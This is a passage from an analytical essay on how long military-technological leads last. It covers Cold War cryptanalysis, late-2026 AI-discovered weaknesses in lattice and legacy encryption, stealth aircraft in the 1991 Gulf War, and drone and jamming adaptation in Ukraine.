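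This lead lasted about sixteen years, much longer than GCHQ's. During that time the United States had a standard cipher that resisted the attack, while designers elsewhere could unknowingly build vulnerable ones. Ciphers later broken with the technique include FEAL, from the Japanese telephone company NTT. It is not publicly known whether the NSA used the technique against foreign ciphers in those years.

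Both secrets ended because outsiders rediscovered the mathematics, without a spy or a captured machine. The Enigma secret was different, since a rival who fully understood the mathematics still would not have known whether Britain was reading a particular German key on a particular day. The two later leads may have lasted as long as they did because few people outside government studied ciphers in the early 1970s. Many more do now, and AI systems can also search for weaknesses, so a purely mathematical lead of sixteen years would be harder to keep.

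## AI discoveries about encryption

In late 2026, AI companies announced two sets of findings about encryption, which news reports often confused. Anthropic published the first set, which concerns new systems designed to resist quantum computers. The second set concerns older systems in everyday use, and its details are still secret. The second set is the better test of technological surprise, because a state that found such weaknesses and kept them secret could use them much as Britain used Ultra.

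### What public-key encryption protects

When someone logs in to a bank's website, their computer and the bank's use public-key encryption to agree on a secret key. They then switch to a symmetric cipher, which is faster and uses that same key to encrypt and decrypt their messages. Computers also use public-key digital signatures to check that software updates are genuine.

The older public-key systems depend on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. RSA, which Cocks found first, depends on factoring large numbers, and elliptic-curve cryptography on a problem about points on a curve. Mathematicians have known since the 1990s that a large enough quantum computer could solve both problems, but nobody has built one.

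An eavesdropper who cannot read encrypted traffic can still record it. The recording includes the exchange in which the two computers agreed on their key, so anyone who later solves the mathematical problem protecting that exchange can recover the key and read the rest. Old messages can still be worth reading decades later. In 1980, American codebreakers were still working on Soviet telegrams from the 1940s. As Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*, the NSA warned in December that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information" to decrypt once they can.

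### The lattice papers of November 30

The US standards agency, NIST, has been publishing post-quantum standards since 2024. The two main ones are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both depend on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Roughly speaking, the user picks a point on the grid and shifts it slightly, and an attacker has to work out which point it was. Both standards use structured lattices, in which an algebraic pattern repeats. The pattern makes keys shorter and calculations quicker, but also gives attackers something to exploit.

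Anthropic's unreleased Claude models found a new quantum algorithm that exploits this pattern. The company showed its results on November 16 to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers, and published them two weeks later. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the algorithm solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. If *n* is the size of each repeating piece and the number of pieces stays fixed, the running time grows roughly as

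*n*^(*c* × log *n*)

where *c* is a constant. Take *c* as 1 and logarithms to base 2. At *n* = 256 the formula gives 2^64 steps, and at *n* = 512 it gives 2^81, or about 130,000 times as many. An exponential algorithm that needs 2^*n* steps would go from 2^256 to 2^512, which multiplies the work by a number with 78 digits. Designers had counted on growth much closer to the second kind.

These figures show only how the work grows and leave out large constants, so the attack would actually take an enormous amount of computation. CIRG used AI models to help optimize the attack and estimate the computation required, and found that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Earlier attacks need vastly less computation, and even they are far from practical. The new algorithm's advantage also appears as *n* grows, but the stronger versions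 of the standards keep *n* at 256 and add more pieces instead.

Some results favor the defender. Anthropic reported no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, which lack the repeating pattern. Other findings strengthened the theory behind unstructured lattices, which CIRG counts as meaningful evidence that they are secure. Systems that use them are less efficient, but designers can fall back on them. Failed attacks are also informative, so CIRG asked AI companies to report which systems resisted their models and how much effort they spent on each.

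Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits also concluded in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography. On December 3, NIST (2026) stated that it had assessed the work and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. However, Anthropic wrote that the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", and CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon. CIRG also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run slightly faster than expected on ordinary computers. These attacks build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard some logic problems are.

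CIRG still advises organizations to keep moving to the new standards, because a far smaller quantum computer could break the old ones. It recommends using the highest security level an application can support, and hybrids, which combine two systems so that an attacker has to break both. No army could use the new algorithm now, because it needs a machine that doesn't exist and would be slower than other attacks that are already infeasible.

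### The weaknesses that companies disclosed in private

On December 2, the US Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". The agencies judged that recent advances in AI did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography.

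The same day, NSA (2026) advised operators of national security systems, which carry classified and military information, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography at once. It called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat". A threat can be significant without being immediate, but many readers took the two phrases as contradictory. *Why AI Could Threaten Encryption Before Quantum Computing* (Alspach, 2026) reports that eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's guidance. British and Australian agencies also called for a faster move, according to *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026).

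Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies said the findings are unrelated to the lattice papers, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

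Neither the companies nor the agencies have named the affected systems. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), by an independent security researcher, collects what outsiders have pieced together. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, an internet company that received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography are affected. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that one widely used system was "broken". These reports are unconfirmed. Cryptographers call a system broken if any attack beats the strength it should have, whether that attack takes a day of computing or a billion years, so the size of the weakness matters more than which system has it.

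Several experts urged calm. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, called the issue a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency. Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy (2026), in *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You*, called the news a big deal but "not the end of the world", since better algorithms are already available. Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. They spoke before the companies confirmed the weaknesses, but the companies' statement does not contradict them. Bank customers have little reason to worry about a weakness that nobody can yet exploit, but governments that must keep secrets for decades have more reason to.

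### If a state had found a practical attack and kept silent

AI found weaknesses in the older encryption systems before there was a quantum computer able to break them. The security industry had long assumed that the quantum computer would come first. The argument about AI relies mostly on this kind of surprise, in which progress comes sooner than expected. As far as anyone outside government knows, the discovery gave no country a military advantage, because the companies told the US government, which then warned everyone.

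The companies were the first to disclose the weaknesses, but an intelligence agency may have found them years ago. Soghoian points out that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew of them.

Suppose a state's AI finds a practical attack at the start of 2027 and the state tells nobody. Its codebreakers could start decrypting the traffic they had already stored. They would not need a factory, and they could test the attack on a recorded message, because a correct key turns gibberish into readable text. In the Second World War, Bletchley Park took about a year to get decrypted air force messages to commanders in a useful form. A modern intelligence agency already has channels for that, so it might go from discovery to first use in weeks.

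The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the danger to the defender as an inequality. Secrets are exposed if

*x* + *y* > *z*

where *x* is the number of years a message must stay secret, *y* the number of years the move to new encryption will take, and *z* the number of years until someone can break the old kind. If messages must stay secret for ten years and the move takes eight, the old encryption has to hold for eighteen years. Planners usually treat *z* as the date of the first large quantum computer. In the imagined case *z* is already zero and the defender doesn't know it.

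Weapons designs are especially exposed because they stay sensitive for as long as the weapon is in service. If a rival state had recorded an encrypted file on the noise of a Columbia-class submarine, the file could still help it hunt the submarine in the 2080s. Moving to post-quantum cryptography protects only messages sent afterward, because nobody can re-encrypt a copy that a rival has already stored.

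The state could also forge digital signatures, for example to pass off its own software as a supplier's update. That would do more damage than reading messages but would be riskier, because investigators might find the false update and wonder how it got a valid signature. Reading stored traffic leaves no such evidence. The British faced a similar choice each time they considered using Ultra to attack a ship, because the attack might reveal that they had broken the enemy's codes.

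### Deadlines for the new encryption

Defenders fix this by replacing the old systems, which takes years even when everyone knows about the problem. An NSA rulebook called CNSA 2.0 sets a January 1 deadline for national security systems (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). President Trump's Executive Order 14412, signed in June 2026, sets later dates for government systems. In March, Google recommended an earlier date (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*).

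| Systems | Deadline or target |
|---|---|
| Newly bought equipment for US national security systems | January 1, 2027 |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems | First half of 2027 |
| Google's recommended date for migration | 2029 |
| High-value and high-impact US systems, agreeing on keys | 2030 |
| High-value and high-impact US systems, signatures | 2031 |
| The rest of the US agencies' migration | 2035 |

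Key exchange probably comes before signatures in the migration because an attacker who breaks an old key exchange can read stored messages, while a forged signature is useful only as long as someone still accepts that kind of signature. The government's dates may soon change, since Soghoian reports that NIST has promised a faster timetable for retiring the older standards. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their own migrations several years from now, but moved them up after their discoveries.

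Web traffic has moved fastest to post-quantum encryption, because a few companies control the main browsers and can update them remotely. Cloudflare reported that by late 2025 more than half of the human-generated web traffic on its network used post-quantum key exchange. This traffic would stay protected even if an attacker had recorded it and could break the older systems. Google and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, sped up their plans again after the December warnings.

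Most other organizations first have to find every place where they use the old methods, including inside products they bought. Alspach cites security experts who expect many organizations to need several years to switch. Sabin adds that manufacturers build some protections into equipment for life, so a fix may mean buying new hardware. This is a problem for armed forces, which keep radios, satellites and missiles for decades.

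Replacing encryption quickly is also risky. Soghoian compares the work to fixing computers that stored years as two digits before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. A botched update can shut down a system without any attack. The post-quantum algorithms are also less proven than the ones they replace. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the NSA's urgency because the new algorithms are all relatively recent. Hybrid systems, which combine old and new encryption, reduce this risk because an attacker would have to break both.

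### What would limit the codebreaker's gain

Even a practical attack on the older public-key systems would leave many military messages safe. Two units that receive a symmetric key by courier do not need a public-key exchange, so their recorded traffic contains nothing the attack could break. Delivering keys by courier is an older method, but it remains an option when there are few users. Symmetric ciphers offer less protection against such an attack on the internet, because the parties usually agree on the key by public-key methods.

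The NSA's December guidance told operators to find and remove several methods that are not on its approved list for national security systems, including some that websites and software makers use widely. Matishak and Martin note that the guidance does not describe these methods as broken. If the secret weaknesses are in them, the most sensitive American networks should be at less risk than most, although the instruction to look for the methods suggests that some of these networks may still use them. Contractors, ports and railroads would be easier targets, and an enemy could learn much about a deployment from their messages.

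Many modern systems create a new key for each session, so an attacker must solve a new problem each time. How much protection this gives depends on the cost of each solution. If one took $10,000 worth of computing, reading a million recorded sessions would cost $10 billion, and the attacker would have to choose targets carefully. At a dollar each, the attacker could read them all for $1 million.

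A codebreaker also needs intercepted messages to decrypt. A state that has tapped an undersea cable may hold years of foreign email, but it will have recorded little from a command bunker connected by its own buried lines. The state also needs forces that can act on what it learns. In 1941, the defenders of Crete had warning of the German invasion from decrypted messages but still lost the island.

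A state that kept its discovery secret would still have to protect its own systems, and doing so might reveal the discovery. After the NSA published its list of methods to remove, Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred which systems the hidden discovery probably affected. A foreign intelligence agency could make the same inference and use its own AI to study those systems.

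### Whether secrecy could last

Rediscovery ended both Cold War leads in cryptography, and AI should make rediscovery faster. Anthropic and OpenAI reached their findings separately, within months of each other. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News, cites estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. If that gap held for cryptanalysis, an exclusive lead might last about three months, compared with sixteen years for differential cryptanalysis.

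The comparison is probably too simple, because a general gap between models is a poor guide to how long it takes to find one particular weakness. A rival may also look in the wrong place or devote less computing to the search. More importantly, rediscovery does not automatically protect the victim. If two hostile intelligence agencies find the same weakness, both have good reason to keep it secret, and the victim remains exposed until its own researchers find it or someone publishes it.

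There is a dispute about who may do such research. According to Geo News, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused their AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request, Anthropic as early as October. The NSA is considering rules that would give it a first look at significant findings and require security clearances for sensitive work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to make these decisions. Soghoian argued that foreign companies would do the research instead, since "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Critics quoted in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) also think the controls would harm national security.

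The critics have the stronger case if the aim is defense. Pausing American research does not stop a rival from looking for weaknesses, and it delays the warning that would let defenders start replacing a weak system. A first look would help an agency that wants to exploit a weakness before anyone repairs it. The NSA both breaks foreign ciphers and protects American ones, so under such a rule it would help decide whether the public hears about the next discovery.

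## Stealth aircraft and precision weapons in the 1991 Gulf War

A rival with good AI might rediscover a weakness in a cipher within months, but copying an advanced aircraft takes far longer. Since the 1980s the United States has led the world in stealth, the technology that makes aircraft hard for radar to detect. Stealth aircraft and laser-guided bombs became famous in early 1991, when an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. Leopold Aschenbrenner uses that war to show the military value of a technological lead.

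### Aschenbrenner's analogy

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that the Gulf War shows how a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology can be decisive. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world. The coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery, and the Iraqis had had plenty of time to dig in. Attackers normally want three to five times the defender's numbers against such positions, yet the ground war lasted only 100 hours. Aschenbrenner counts 292 coalition dead against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, and 31 coalition tanks lost against more than 3,000. He attributes the result to guided weapons, early stealth, better sensors and fighters, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

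He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much as the technological gap did in 1991. The analogy holds only if technology explains the war's outcome and AI can open a gap of that size within a few years.

### From a Soviet theory to an American aircraft

By the early 1970s, American aircraft seemed to stand little chance against radar-guided defenses. Soviet-made defenses had shot down many American aircraft over Vietnam and many Israeli ones in the war of 1973. *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* (Westwick, 2021) describes the research that offered a solution. Since the 1950s, the US Air Force had paid university physicists to work out how radar waves scatter from simple shapes such as plates, cylinders and cones. In 1962, Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist at the Soviet Defense Ministry's main radar institute, published a theory that filled a gap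 in these calculations by accounting for waves scattered by an object's edges. American designers read it because the Air Force had Soviet technical papers translated.

In 1974 the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, set out to cut the distance at which Soviet radars could detect an aircraft by a factor of ten. An aircraft's radar cross-section measures how large it looks to radar, and

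detection distance ∝ (radar cross-section)^(1/4)

so the designers had to make the cross-section 10,000 times smaller. Halving it would have shortened the distance by only 16 percent. With the full reduction, a radar that could see an ordinary aircraft 200 miles away would see the new one at 20 miles. At 600 miles an hour, the defenders would have two minutes to react instead of twenty.

Shape mattered more than radar-absorbing coatings in hiding an aircraft from radar. Lockheed's designers treated an aircraft as a collection of simple shapes and used a computer to add up the radar echoes from each. The resulting aircraft was made of flat panels and was so unstable that computers had to adjust the controls faster than any pilot could. Some of Lockheed's senior engineers objected that aerodynamics should decide an aircraft's shape, and the project moved ahead only after managers put radar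 experts in charge. Northrop gave its aerodynamicists more say and lost the contest, although it later won the contract for the B-2 stealth bomber.

| Step | Years | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Ufimtsev's theory to the start of the program | 1962–1974 | Theory, computer codes, measuring echoes from models |
| Start of the program to the first flight of Have Blue, Lockheed's prototype | 1974–1977 | Calculating shapes, then 20 months from contract to flight |
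| Have Blue to the first flight of the F-117 | 1977–1981 | Flight tests, then production design and building, with 31 months from contract to flight |
| First flight to service | 1981–1983 | Testing, production and training |

The lead time was 21 years from Ufimtsev's theory, or nine from the start of the program. AI could have saved the most time before 1976, when the work was mainly theory, calculation and choosing a shape. Even if AI had eliminated those fourteen years, seven years of building, flying and training would have remained. AI might also have shortened part of this later work, such as writing the flight-control software.

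Much of the difficulty was in manufacturing. Workers had to make the panels to tighter tolerances than anyone had needed before, and the coatings changed with temperature, pressure and humidity. One Lockheed manager said the materials seemed to have a metabolism. Both companies put designers and production staff in the same building so workers could tell designers when a part was impossible to make.

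Secrecy contributed little to the American lead. The Soviets learned of the stealth program from the American trade press by 1975, within a year or so of its start, although Washington did not admit that the F-117 existed until 1988. Soviet strategists also recognized the military importance of combining stealth with precision weapons before most Americans did, but the Soviet Union still did not field an equivalent.

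### Losses, forecasts and the GAO review

The air campaign began on January 17, 1991, and lasted 43 days. The main ground war took up the last 100 hours. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996) puts the coalition's losses at 240 dead out of 795,000 troops, or fewer than one in 3,000. Israel's loss rate in the 1967 Six-Day War, also a one-sided victory, was more than ten times higher. The most accurate published forecast of coalition casualties was too high by a factor of three, and most were too high by a factor of more than ten.

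The Defense Department said that F-117s struck over 30 percent of all strategic targets on the first night, including headquarters, power stations and air defenses. *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), a review by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reports that over the whole campaign F-117s took part in attacks on 209 (59 percent) of the 357 strategic targets whose damage American intelligence assessed.

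The department had also reported that 80 percent of the bombs dropped by F-117s hit their targets. The GAO found that about a third of the reported hits had no video to support them or conflicted with other records. Analysts in the F-117 unit had counted some bombs as hits although they landed up to 540 feet from the aiming point. Without the doubtful cases, the hit rate falls to 55 percent. Bad weather and mechanical trouble also stopped F-117s from dropping any bombs in a quarter of their planned strikes. The chance that a planned strike would hit was therefore between

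0.75 × 0.55 = 41 percent and 0.75 × 0.80 = 60 percent.

Lockheed claimed that on the first night F-117s struck 37 important targets and made Iraq's air defense system collapse. The F-117 unit's records show hits on 21 of the 37. Of the 11 air defense targets that intelligence analysts assessed, 8 needed another attack. Many other aircraft also attacked air defenses that night, and on the fifth day Air Force intelligence still described the Iraqi system as "down but not out".

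Iraq did not shoot down or damage any F-117s. Across the campaign, the aircraft that the GAO studied were lost or damaged 1.7 times per 1,000 strikes. At that rate, about three F-117s would have been lost or damaged in the 1,702 strikes in which they dropped bombs. Counting losses alone, the GAO estimated that the most probable number was zero for any type of aircraft, stealthy or not, that flew as many missions. F-117s also flew only at night and at medium altitude, where few aircraft of any kind were lost or damaged. The F-111F and the F-16, which are not stealthy, each flew at least as many night strikes and also lost no aircraft at night.

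A laser-guided bomb steers toward a laser spot that the crew shines on the target. The maker of the most advanced type advertised it with the slogan "one target, one bomb". In the GAO's sample of 20 targets, crews dropped four bombs per target on average, and at least two on each. Guided weapons made up 8 percent of the munitions used and 84 percent of their cost.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* attacked an earlier summary of the review for giving the impression that stealthy aircraft and guided weapons had performed no better than older, cheaper ones. Defenders of the new weapons have a good case on accuracy. According to a former secretary of the Air Force, hitting a target the size of an aircraft shelter could take 9,000 bombs in the Second World War and 300 in Vietnam, but only one in 1991. Even if it took four in 1991, that was still a 75th of the number needed in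 Vietnam. The GAO's evidence is stronger against the claim that stealth by itself opened the way to Baghdad.

### Biddle's argument about Iraqi mistakes

The defense analyst Stephen Biddle thinks technology explains the coalition's low losses only in combination with Iraqi incompetence. Bombing destroyed about 48 percent of Iraq's tanks in the area but less than 24 percent of those in the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops. Some 2,000 tanks survived, and Biddle estimates that at least 600 of them fought back. By comparison, the whole German army in Normandy had fewer than 500 tanks in July 1944.

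Better American tanks don't explain the result either. The US Marines fought mostly in tanks of 1960s design, without the sights, guns or armor of the Army's M1A1, yet lost fewer tanks than the Army did. In exercises in the Mojave Desert, a well-trained American unit playing the enemy with simulated Soviet tanks almost always beat units equipped with the M1A1. Poor Iraqi soldiering cannot be the whole explanation, because attackers with an equally large advantage in skill in earlier wars had suffered losses at least ten times as heavy.

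Biddle's main evidence comes from the battle of 73 Easting, which an American cavalry regiment fought in a sandstorm on February 26. The regiment destroyed 113 Iraqi armored vehicles and lost one to Iraqi fire. The Republican Guard had piled loose sand around its tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles stopped no shells and marked the tanks' positions from thousands of meters away. The Guard's forward outposts gave no warning of the attack. Researchers had built a detailed computer simulation of the battle and could rerun it with these mistakes corrected or American advantages removed.

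| American advantages | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| As in the real battle | Poor positions and no warning | 2 |
| As in the real battle | No warning | 5 |
| As in the real battle | Poor positions | about 2 |
| As in the real battle | Neither | almost 50 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions and no warning | 16 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions | 39 |
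| No thermal sights or control of the air | Poor positions and no warning | 40 |
| As in the real battle, but in a straggling formation | Poor positions and no warning | more than 25 |

Thermal sights detect heat, so American gunners could see through the sandstorm. A properly dug-in tank stays hidden until its own crew sees a target, which forces the attacker to fight at close range, where better sights help little. Biddle concludes that new technology mainly makes mistakes more damaging, so it widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but changes much less when both sides are skilled.

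Those who credit sensors and precision see the bombing as the turning point. *Air Campaign Against the Iraqi Army in the Kuwaiti Theater of Operations* (Frostic, 1994) calls it a "unique milestone in military history". They can also reply to Biddle that the technology caused some of the Iraqi mistakes. After weeks of air attack, crews had learned to leave their tanks and take shelter when they heard explosions, and at 73 Easting many probably mistook the first tank shells for an air raid. Biddle accepts this indirect effect, but it does not explain why the Guard failed to dig in.

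The simulation supports both sides about equally. Correcting the Iraqi mistakes raised American losses from 2 to almost 50, and removing the American advantages raised them from 2 to 40. When the Americans had all their technology in the simulation, a single mistake was enough to cause disaster for the Iraqis, and few real armies would avoid every mistake under those conditions.

Aschenbrenner's account leaves out much of this. The Iraqis did have time to dig in, but the Republican Guard did it badly. According to Biddle, the coalition clearly outnumbered the Iraqis in the theater overall, though not in some of the key battles. The coalition also had nearly six months to prepare, and the GAO notes that Iraq used few if any electronic countermeasures. Against a competent rival with its own jammers, the more advanced side would probably suffer far heavier losses, even with a similar technological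 gap.

One of Biddle's findings does support Aschenbrenner's argument. The coalition's advantages were so varied that it had some weapon to exploit almost any Iraqi mistake, and a state ahead in every field would have still more ways to exploit mistakes. Its sensors might also find a well-hidden tank, which those of 1991 could not. The simulation covered only the technology of its time, so it cannot rule this out.

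### Serbia, long-wave radar and China

On March 27, 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Serbia, a Serbian battery shot down an F-117 with a type of Soviet missile dating from the early 1960s. The F-117 had been in service for sixteen years. The Serbs had devised tactics to make up for their old equipment, and Russia and China later examined the wreck, according to The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019). The loss showed that stealth aircraft were vulnerable but not useless, since Serbia shot down no other F-117s.

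Low-frequency radar, which uses long waves, is a more general countermeasure. Shaping works best when an aircraft's surfaces are much larger than the radar's wavelength. Waves a meter or two long are about the size of a tail fin, so shaping cannot deflect them as well and the echo is stronger. Such radars can warn that a stealth aircraft is approaching, but they usually cannot locate it precisely enough to guide a missile, so the defender still needs another sensor.

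China has invested in both stealth aircraft and defenses against them. Its J-20 stealth fighter entered service around 2017, about 34 years after the American F-117 and 12 years after the F-22, which it resembles more closely. According to a US Air Force analysis reported in Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026), China overrates the technology and underrates the way American forces combine stealth with everything else in an air campaign. Germany had a similar problem in 1940, when it had radar but had not integrated it well into its air defenses.

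### Why copying took so long

China had a lot of help with stealth. Ufimtsev's theory was public, American professors had been publishing on stealth since the 1980s, and from the 2000s Chinese spies and hackers targeted American secrets on a massive scale. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) ask why this was not enough for China to catch up, when earlier powers had copied weapons quickly. Most of Japan's warships in 1905 were British-built, for example, but by 1913 Japan had commissioned battleships faster and heavier than their British counterparts.

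Modern combat aircraft are hard to copy partly because they are so complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. If any two parts can interfere with each other, 300 parts make about 45,000 pairs to check, and 300,000 parts make about 45 billion. Most pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do. Software has grown too, from 1,000 lines in the F-4 fighter of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35 of 2015. A country that steals the designs needs an advanced industry of its own to make much use of them.

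Much of the necessary knowledge is also tacit, meaning that skilled people have it but have never written it down. The Gillis article in War on the Rocks quotes former defense secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors, who wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". Kelly Johnson, who founded Lockheed's secret design shop, said that the Soviets could not have built his SR-71 spy plane even with the blueprints, because they could not cut, shape and weld titanium as his workers did.

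Testing experience is just as hard to steal. When Lockheed added radar-absorbing material to its U-2 spy plane, the change spoiled the aerodynamics, and the pilot died in the first test. A couple of loose fasteners can make a stealth fighter detectable. The Gillis wrote in The Diplomat in 2019 that the J-20 still had weak engines, trouble with its flight-control software and a less stealthy layout than the F-22.

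The political scientist Robert Farley objected that China was still ahead of every country except the United States. The Gillis replied that second place may be worth little, because small flaws let an enemy detect an aircraft from farther away. They seem to overstate this, since the radar formula implies that a copy with ten times the original's cross-section is detected at only 1.8 times the distance. In the earlier example, that would be 36 miles instead of 20, which is still far better than 200. The flaw would matter most in a fight between two stealth fighters, where the pilot who sees the other first has a large advantage. Their judgment of the J-20 is also dated, because China has since built the aircraft in large numbers.

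### What AI would do for the copier

AI would probably help a country copying stealth aircraft most by managing their complexity. It could write and check flight software, search a design for parts that interfere with each other, and work out from stolen files why the original designers made their choices. Software was one of China's weak points in 2019, and writing it is now among AI's strongest skills.

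Tacit knowledge is a harder problem because it isn't written down for an AI to read. A country copying the aircraft could use AI to rediscover the missing skills, but its factory would still have to make and scrap a lot of panels. The leader's skills may also become easier to steal if robots make its aircraft, because much of what machinists once knew by touch will then exist as software and sensor records, which a spy can copy. Testing would remain slow, since the copying country would still need radar ranges, test aircraft and many hours of flying.

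The leader faces the same obstacles. For the leader to field a new generation of aircraft within a few years, as Aschenbrenner imagines, its AI would have to deal with complexity, shop-floor skill and testing much faster than people can. A rival that developed a similar AI, or stole the leader's, could then do the same. If AI cannot overcome these obstacles, the copier will stay behind for a long time, but the leader's new aircraft will also arrive slowly.

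## Drones and jamming in Ukraine

China fielded a stealth fighter about 34 years after the American F-117 entered service, whereas Ukrainian engineers copied a new kind of Russian drone in a week. The Russian and Ukrainian armies have continually redesigned their small drones since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. The most common attack drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which usually has four rotors and carries an explosive charge. The pilot steers it into the target using goggles that show the view from its camera.

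The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) attributes 60 percent of Russian losses to FPV drones. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, credits small drones with about 80 percent of casualties but states elsewhere that artillery still causes most of them, so the exact share is uncertain.

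### Why new versions arrive within weeks

Workshops build FPV drones from commercial parts. According to Molloy, they depend almost entirely on China for some of these parts, including motors, magnets and processors. A new design seldom needs a new factory, and no crew dies if the design fails.

A software change is often enough to counter jamming. *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt* (2024), testimony to Congress, reports that Ukrainian units able to reprogram their own drones had an efficiency of about 50 percent, while those that had to wait for a company to do it struggled to reach 20 percent. By contrast, a new block of software for the American F-35 fighter can take years.

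Drone makers are also in close contact with the soldiers who use their products. Sweijs, Tenenbaum and Feldhusen (2026), in *Lessons from the Jungle for the Zoo*, spoke to 28 soldiers, officials and others in Kyiv in autumn 2025. They found that most innovations came from trial and error between frontline brigades and workshops, and that successful ones spread to other brigades.

Combat serves as a test of Ukraine's drones. Ukraine's defense ministry counted 819,737 successful drone strikes in 2025, or more than 2,200 a day, all confirmed by video, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026). Engineers can also learn from the strikes that fail. Molloy reports that a major modification to a long-range drone takes four to six weeks, and that FPV drones change even faster.

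Even in this war, a developer with a good design can wait years for a state contract. The Ukrainian start-up Cascade Systems built the first versions of Lima, a jammer that misleads satellite-guided weapons, in 2022. The army began using it in July 2024, but state contracts came only at the end of 2025, as Melkozerova (2026) reports in *Ukraine's latest defense against Russian missiles*.

### From radio control to fiber-optic cable

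Ukrainian units were using FPV drones in 2022, and Russian units had them in numbers by the following year. The obvious countermeasure was to jam the radio link by broadcasting noise on the drone's frequency. The jammer has an advantage because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If a drone is 5 kilometers from its pilot and 500 meters from a jammer of equal power, the noise reaches it

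(5,000 / 500)² = 100

times more strongly than the pilot's commands.

Drone makers responded by changing frequencies. In 2023, FPV drones mostly used two bands, at 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they were using frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and Molloy reports that the front had too few jammers to cover the whole range. Patt estimated in 2024 that a radio lasted about three months before Russian jamming forced its users to reprogram or replace it.

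Fiber-optic control replaced the radio link with a glass fiber, about as thin as a hair, that the drone unreels as it flies. The fiber carries the pilot's commands and the camera's picture, and jammers cannot affect it. Russia fielded these drones first, although *Russian Drone Warfare* (2025) points out that wire-guided weapons were not new. The Ukrainian radio expert Serhiy Beskrestnov documented a Russian fiber drone on March 7, 2024, and Ukrainians had reproduced it a week later.

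The quick copy did not help most Ukrainian units because fiber was scarce. One manufacturer told Molloy that it built its first fiber drone in 2022, two years before the Russian one, but that 500 meters of cable cost $1,000. At that price, 20 kilometers would have cost $40,000. Fiber production grew from zero only in 2024 and 2025.

Russian drones, particularly fiber-optic ones, threatened every road into several towns in eastern Ukraine. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian drone innovations are likely achieving effects battlefield air interdiction* describes how Ukrainian forces put up nets to protect the highways. By September 2026, fiber-optic drones made up 70 percent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about 20 percent, according to Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026). Russia's advantage lasted a week if measured to Ukraine's first copy, but probably a year or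 more if measured to when Ukraine had copies in useful numbers.

The cable adds weight and catches on trees, so the drones had to fly slowly through wooded parts of Russia's Kursk region, where Ukrainian soldiers shot them down with shotguns. In October 2026, Ukraine was deploying a fence-like device that snags and cuts the cables, as Chapple reports in *«Розумний колючий дріт»* ("Smart barbed wire"). A fiber drone could typically fly 15 to 25 kilometers in January 2026, but by November a Chinese company was selling reels of up to 100 kilometers in Russia, according to Safronov's *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (2026).

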